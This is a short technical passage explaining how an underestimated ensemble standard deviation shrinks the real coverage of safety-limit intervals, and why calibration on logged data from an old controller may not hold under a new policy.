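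An error in the size of an uncertainty estimate matters more when the estimate is used to enforce a safety limit. If an ensemble's standard deviation is half the correct value, an interval of two ensemble standard deviations on either side of the mean covers only one true standard deviation on either side. For normally distributed errors, that interval contains the true value 68 per cent of the time instead of 95. An operator can estimate the correction factor by comparing forecasts with logged outcomes held out of training. But those logs come from states that the old controller visited, and the factor may be different in the states that the new policy reaches.
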